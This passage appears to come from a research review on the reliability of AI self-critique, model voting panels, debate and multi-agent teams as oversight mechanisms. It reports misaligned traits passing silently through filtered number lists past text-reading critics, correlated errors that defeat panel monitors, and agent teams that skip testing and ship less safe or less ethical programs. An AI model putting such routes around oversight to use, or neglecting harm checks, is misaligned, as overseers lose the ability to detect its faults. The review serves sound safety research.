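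| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below its starting score. Qwen2.5-Coder started highest and lost the most, so these results don't suggest that starting with a better model protects against decline. On a second test, MBPP+, its score fell from 58.2% to 12.7% or less.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification, but their results don't show that self-review was worse than the outside rules. Self-review did better for three of the four models on HumanEval+. On MBPP+, two models did best with no review at all. The outside rules were weak, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. In the fifth round, about 90% of the Qwen programs that passed the compile check ran successfully, compared with 32% of those that passed self-review. Yet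 the model trained with self-review scored higher on HumanEval+. An outside reference helps only if it measures something close to the real goal.

In their account, self-review fails by becoming a rubber stamp, as the model gives its own code higher scores while the code gets worse. They proved that if a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, training with review is identical to training without it. This is true almost by definition, but it shows that the right thing to monitor is whether the model still ranks good programs above bad ones. A general rise in scores would not have let more programs through, because the self-review loops always kept the top quarter. By the simplest measure, Qwen was barely ranking good programs above bad ones by the fifth round, since 32% of the programs it accepted ran successfully, compared with 33% in the loop that accepted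 everything.

Adding outside data did not help either. When freshly verified programs made up 5% of the training set, the model retained 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when it trained only on programs that had passed an automatic check and 36% when nothing was reviewed. This result does not refute the theorems on mixing in real data, because 5% may be too little.

Much of the difference between the forms of review may be due to chance. In another test, Song and colleagues reversed some of the compile check's decisions at random. The model retained 23% of its HumanEval score with no reversals, 4% with 5% reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. Reversing a fifth of the decisions should not improve the result, so the comparison probably needs many more runs. The overall decline is far too large and consistent to be chance, but its cause is less certain. The main comparison did not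 include a model retrained on human-written code, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the retraining procedure itself.

### A limit on drift

Developers need a rule for stopping a loop that can do this much damage in five rounds. *SAHOO* proposes a limit of 0.44 on its Goal Drift Index, which compares each new answer with the first one on meaning (38% of the weight), the overall distribution of answers (29%), structure (21%) and vocabulary (12%). Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds, and the procedure was supposed to stop if the index passed the limit. The model received feedback through prompts and its weights did not change, so the experiment tests the limit during revision rather than retraining.

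Average quality rose from 67% to 80% on code, from 69% to 81% on mathematics, and from 68% to 70% on truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35. Truthfulness, the area closest to values, improved least, and all 170 violations of the experiment's explicit rules occurred there. More than half of these violations involved made-up content.

The way the researchers chose the 0.44 limit gives little reason to treat it as an error threshold, the point at which another round starts to do harm. Experts labelled answers from three rounds of each of 18 calibration tasks, 54 observations in all, according to whether they had drifted substantially. The researchers then picked the value that best reproduced those labels, using a score (F1) that balances missed cases against false alarms. The limit therefore separates answers that experts saw as changed from answers they saw as similar. To find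 where further rounds start to do harm, the researchers would have had to let some loops run past the limit and compare the results, which they did not do.

The index also penalises successful repairs, because a correct program has to differ from a wrong first draft, sometimes by a great deal. A strict limit on the index could therefore stop the loop while it was fixing a serious error. The reported gains are weak evidence for self-critique, because the quality score compared each answer with a reference solution and influenced the next prompt. *SAHOO* gives the share of tasks on which the loop settled as both 27.5% and 91.5%, so the correct figure is unclear.

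### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A text-based drift index works only if a change in a model's aims shows in what it writes. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it did not. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The original model named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the copy trained on the numbers did so more than 60% of the time.

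Harmful traits passed on the same way. Researchers had a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code write lists of numbers, and they removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time, while models trained on numbers from normal models almost never did. Other models could not reliably detect the traits in the numbers.

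The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so the numbers do not encode the trait in a form that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If a teacher is one small training step from the student's starting point, a small step towards imitating the teacher on *any* text can't move the student away from the teacher, and will generally move it closer. When the two models share their initial weights, the changes that make the student imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also tend to reproduce the teacher's other traits.

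This means the critic in a self-critique loop could judge every training example correctly and still let a fault through. It would be right to approve the numbers, because they contain no false or harmful statement. Its measured error rate would be zero, even though each round added an uncounted error. A more capable critic that read only the text might do no better.

Developers face this risk particularly when they return to an earlier base model and train it on text from one of its faulty descendants. The text can bring back some of the faults that restarting was meant to remove after many rounds of training. Generating the text with a model from a different family would remove most of the effect that Cloud and colleagues found. Otherwise, developers would have to look for the fault in the trained model by testing its behaviour on unrelated questions or examining its internal activity.

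## Experiments on voting and debate among models

A model from a different family should make a better critic because it is less likely to share the faults of the model it checks. Developers therefore build panels of models that vote, debate or review one another's work. These panels protect against errors only if the models' errors are largely independent. In the earlier example, where each model had a 20% error rate, a majority of three was wrong 10.4% of the time when errors were independent and 20% of the time when they were shared.

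Most panels fall somewhere in between. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *N* voters are worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With *ρ* = 0.3, eight voters are worth 2.6 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

### How often models make the same mistake

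*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, of 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance if a wrong option was tempting. But shared errors harm a vote equally whether they come from tempting options or shared training.

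When stronger models make mistakes, they are more likely to make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for shared developers and architectures, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found it among 130 models when comparing only models from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07. A less accurate critic can therefore contribute more independent evidence, although adding one does not always improve the vote.

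Even moderate correlation between voters' errors limits how much adding voters can reduce the error of a vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses voters whose errors depend partly on a shared random factor. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the vote's error rate approaches a limit as the number of voters grows. That limit is 3% when the correlation between the voters' underlying tendencies to err is 0.2, 9% when it is 0.4, and 14% when it is 0.6.

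Averages can also hide cases in which every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those questions. A shared-factor model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.1%. That prediction is probably too low, because it used the correlation between right-or-wrong marks, which understates the correlation between underlying tendencies.

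*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the loss for a panel of nine models from seven families. On two of the three datasets, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

| Dataset | Best single judge | Vote of nine | Predicted vote with independent errors | Independent votes the panel is worth |
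|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 92% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96% | 2.5 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

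*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on a legal test. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Forecasting errors may be even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Surprising events push every forecaster's error in the same direction, so shared bias accounts for only part of such a correlation. The comparison with people is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research.

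Some panels do work well. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and agreement with other models determined which to keep. On the benchmark with the largest gain, this method scored 56.7%, compared with 36.7% for the first model's own most common answer. Different models' errors were less correlated than the errors in one model's repeated attempts. Open-ended answers probably help too, because there are many possible wrong answers and models seldom agree on the same one by chance.

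Developers might also be able to choose models whose errors are more independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the writings of 38 models in pairs to measure how much structure each pair shared. The pairs with the most similar structure scored 0.167 for shared wrong answers on other tests, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Differences in the meaning of the models' writings did not predict more independent errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether panels chosen this way vote more accurately.

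### A million steps without an error

Voting is much more effective when mistakes rarely coincide. Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without an error. Beforehand, they tested how often mistakes coincide by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step was wrong both times. If a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%.

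This vote also requires the model to be right more than 50% of the time at every step, or at least to give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. At a step where the model was right only 40% of the time and always made the same mistake, a lead of three votes would select the right move about 23% of the time, so one such step would probably ruin the run. A few steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which made two votes on the same step less likely to both be wrong.

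The puzzle suited the method for several reasons. Every step was of the same kind and had one right move, so a program could count identical answers. Each model needed only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and its accuracy did not fall noticeably when the puzzle had more disks. The right moves were known, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure accuracy on a sample before paying for the full run.

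Small steps were essential, because the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of moves each answer covers. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they tested only carrying out a plan at this scale. Deciding what an AI system should value is much closer to devising the plan.

### Debate without a reliable gain

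In a debate, models read one another's answers and then answer again, often for several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that this exchange does not raise a model's expected accuracy. In its mathematical account, each debater keeps a tally of support for every answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its support. Suppose 6 of the 10 points in a debater's tally favour the right answer, and the other debaters hold the same beliefs. If the debater reads five answers, three of them will be right on average, and the tally becomes 9 out of 15, still 60%. If all five are right, it rises to 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 47%, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel.

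In general, if a share *p* of *S* points favours the right answer and the debater reads *n* answers, the expected new share is

(*pS* + *pn*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

On a graph of error after a round against error before it, this process lies exactly on the diagonal. The group's expected improvement is zero from any starting point, so there is no threshold.

Choi and colleagues tested debate with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1% and a simple vote 76.9%. When the copies debated before voting, they averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. Debate can lower the group's score even if each member's accuracy stays the same, because members who have read one another's answers are no longer independent, so the final vote corrects fewer of their errors. On arithmetic, a single copy scored 81%, a vote 99%, and three rounds of debate 67%. Since the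 debate score is well below the single copy's, the debaters probably also talked one another out of right answers.

The theorem assumes that debaters only count answers. Several later papers show that debate can improve accuracy if debaters can also tell good answers from bad. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises if debaters give more weight to confident peers and more confident answers are more likely to be correct. In the earlier example, if each right answer adds 1.5 points and each wrong one adds 1, the tally becomes 10.5 out of 16.5, or 64%. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar gain from training debaters to criticise answers more accurately. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents Choi and colleagues' theorem alongside a proof that debate can beat voting when a response strongly consistent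 with the truth is present.

These results are compatible. Debate helps if something in the exchange separates right answers from wrong ones, neither helps nor hurts if nothing does, and hurts if wrong answers are more persuasive. To show how much a perfect signal would add, Choi and colleagues fixed each debater's answer once it was right. The average score after five rounds was 82.9%, but this method requires an answer key.

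### Groups that follow their first majority

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) reports the clearest experimental sign of a starting-error threshold. Groups of models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC, a science test, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. In three further rounds, each model saw how many of its peers had chosen each option, but not their arguments, and answered again. The table shows how often the final consensus was right, as a range across runs.

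| Test | Groups that began mostly right | Groups that began mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 71–100% | 0–32% |
| ARC | 94–100% | 0–36% |

A short calculation predicts the tipping point. Let *p* be the share of models that start with the right answer, and *μ* the share of the wrong models that choose the most popular wrong answer. If models follow the largest group, the right answer wins when *p* exceeds *μ*(1 − *p*), or

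*p* > *μ* / (1 + *μ*)

Hu measured an average *μ* of 61%, which puts the tipping point at 38%. After a small adjustment for the models' confidence, the predictions for four models ranged from 36% to 39%, close to where the outcomes changed. The groups could therefore tolerate a starting error of a little over 60%. This limit is lower when errors are more correlated. It would have been 50% if all the wrong models had chosen the same option, and 75% if they had split evenly among three.

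This can be consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that average accuracy stays roughly flat during a debate, because accuracy can rise on some questions and fall on others. If half the questions start at 70% accuracy and rise to 100%, while the rest start at 30% and fall to zero, the average remains 50%. The two accounts do, however, assume different behaviour. Debaters who respond in proportion to what they read stay where they are on average, while those who adopt the majority answer produce the S-shaped curve that a threshold requires.

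Hu's groups were small and mostly drawn from one model family. The groups that began mostly wrong also had the hardest questions, so difficulty may explain part of the difference in outcomes. An experimenter could separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of starting mostly wrong by giving groups different false tallies for the same question.

Neither increasing the group from 6 to 24 models nor hiding the models' confidence from one another made a difference. Mixed groups scored 60–66% on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71–77%. When a minority had the right answer, the others outvoted it in 71–100% of cases, although each run contained only 5 to 21 such cases.

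Hu also looked for a filter that would block harmful revisions and allow helpful ones. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the filter needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Hu scored signals, such as the model's stated confidence, by how often they ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and the best signals scored between 64% and 89% across six model families. In a simulation of groups that began with at least four wrong answers for every right one, a signal had to score about 96% to prevent nearly all collapses. At 89%, 41% of these groups still settled on the wrong answer. Altering the models' internal activity changed how often they revised, but within the normal range it affected harmful and helpful revisions almost equally.

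Independent peers did help. When a panel unanimously favoured a wrong answer, a single model was about 2.2 times as likely to abandon a right one as when the panel was mixed. Hu also recommends adding information the group lacks, through retrieved evidence or an external verifier, but did not test either in the group experiments.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also fail because its members do not look for errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The two goals could not both be met, because treating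 only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did, in some cases far more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A test of a single agent, or of a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another task.

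Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Team members tested the complete program on real data less often, and when they noticed harm, they tried to fix it less often. Each tended to work only on its assigned part. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team on the sepsis task, and how much of that gain disappears after controlling for whether anyone tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

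| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document set out the safety requirements, and seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them test more. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. Group chat helped inconsistently, and so did peer review, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system.

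The link between checking and safety could partly reflect other differences between careful and careless runs. But appointing a lead changed both checking and safety, which is better evidence that responsibility matters. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where checking consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. A program that treated every patient would score 100% on safety, so Srinivasan and colleagues aimed to match the single agent's balance between safety and cost. They did not establish that this balance was right.

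Adding critics to a self-critique loop may therefore not raise the error correction rate. If each of eight agents has a 10% chance of testing the whole system, the chance that at least one does so is 57%, and a single agent with a clear duty to test could do better than all eight.

### When there is no answer key

For a question of value, a developer could not tell which side of Hu's tipping point a group was on, because agreement would rise in either case. Hu cites work by De Marzo and colleagues in which individually aligned agents passed a tipping point and settled into a stable but collectively misaligned consensus.

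Voting may also have little accuracy to amplify when models predict human preferences. In Choi and colleagues' test of how well models predict which responses people prefer, voting raised Qwen's score from 47.7% to 48.7%, compared with the rise from 81% to 99% in arithmetic. More capable judges may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that their accuracy advantage largely disappeared on a set of safety preferences.

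Correlated errors also become harder to measure. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and treated the difference from a human rating as the error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies. But if the human rating was unusual, every model would appear to err in the same direction. Kohli's annotators also often disagreed, so some of the panel's errors may have been defensible readings that a minority of annotators shared.

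Srinivasan and colleagues came closest to questions of value when they asked teams to write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Another Claude model scored the proposals using criteria drawn from Claude's constitution, so a fault common to the Claude family could have affected both the proposals and their scores.

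Developers can still preserve some independence by recording each model's answer before it sees the others. People could then review the disagreements, but they would also need to check a random sample of the unanimous answers to find faults the models share. If 9% of unanimous answers were wrong, as on Kohli's MNLI items, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one wrong answer. If only 1% were wrong, the sample would need about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of including one, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the fault.
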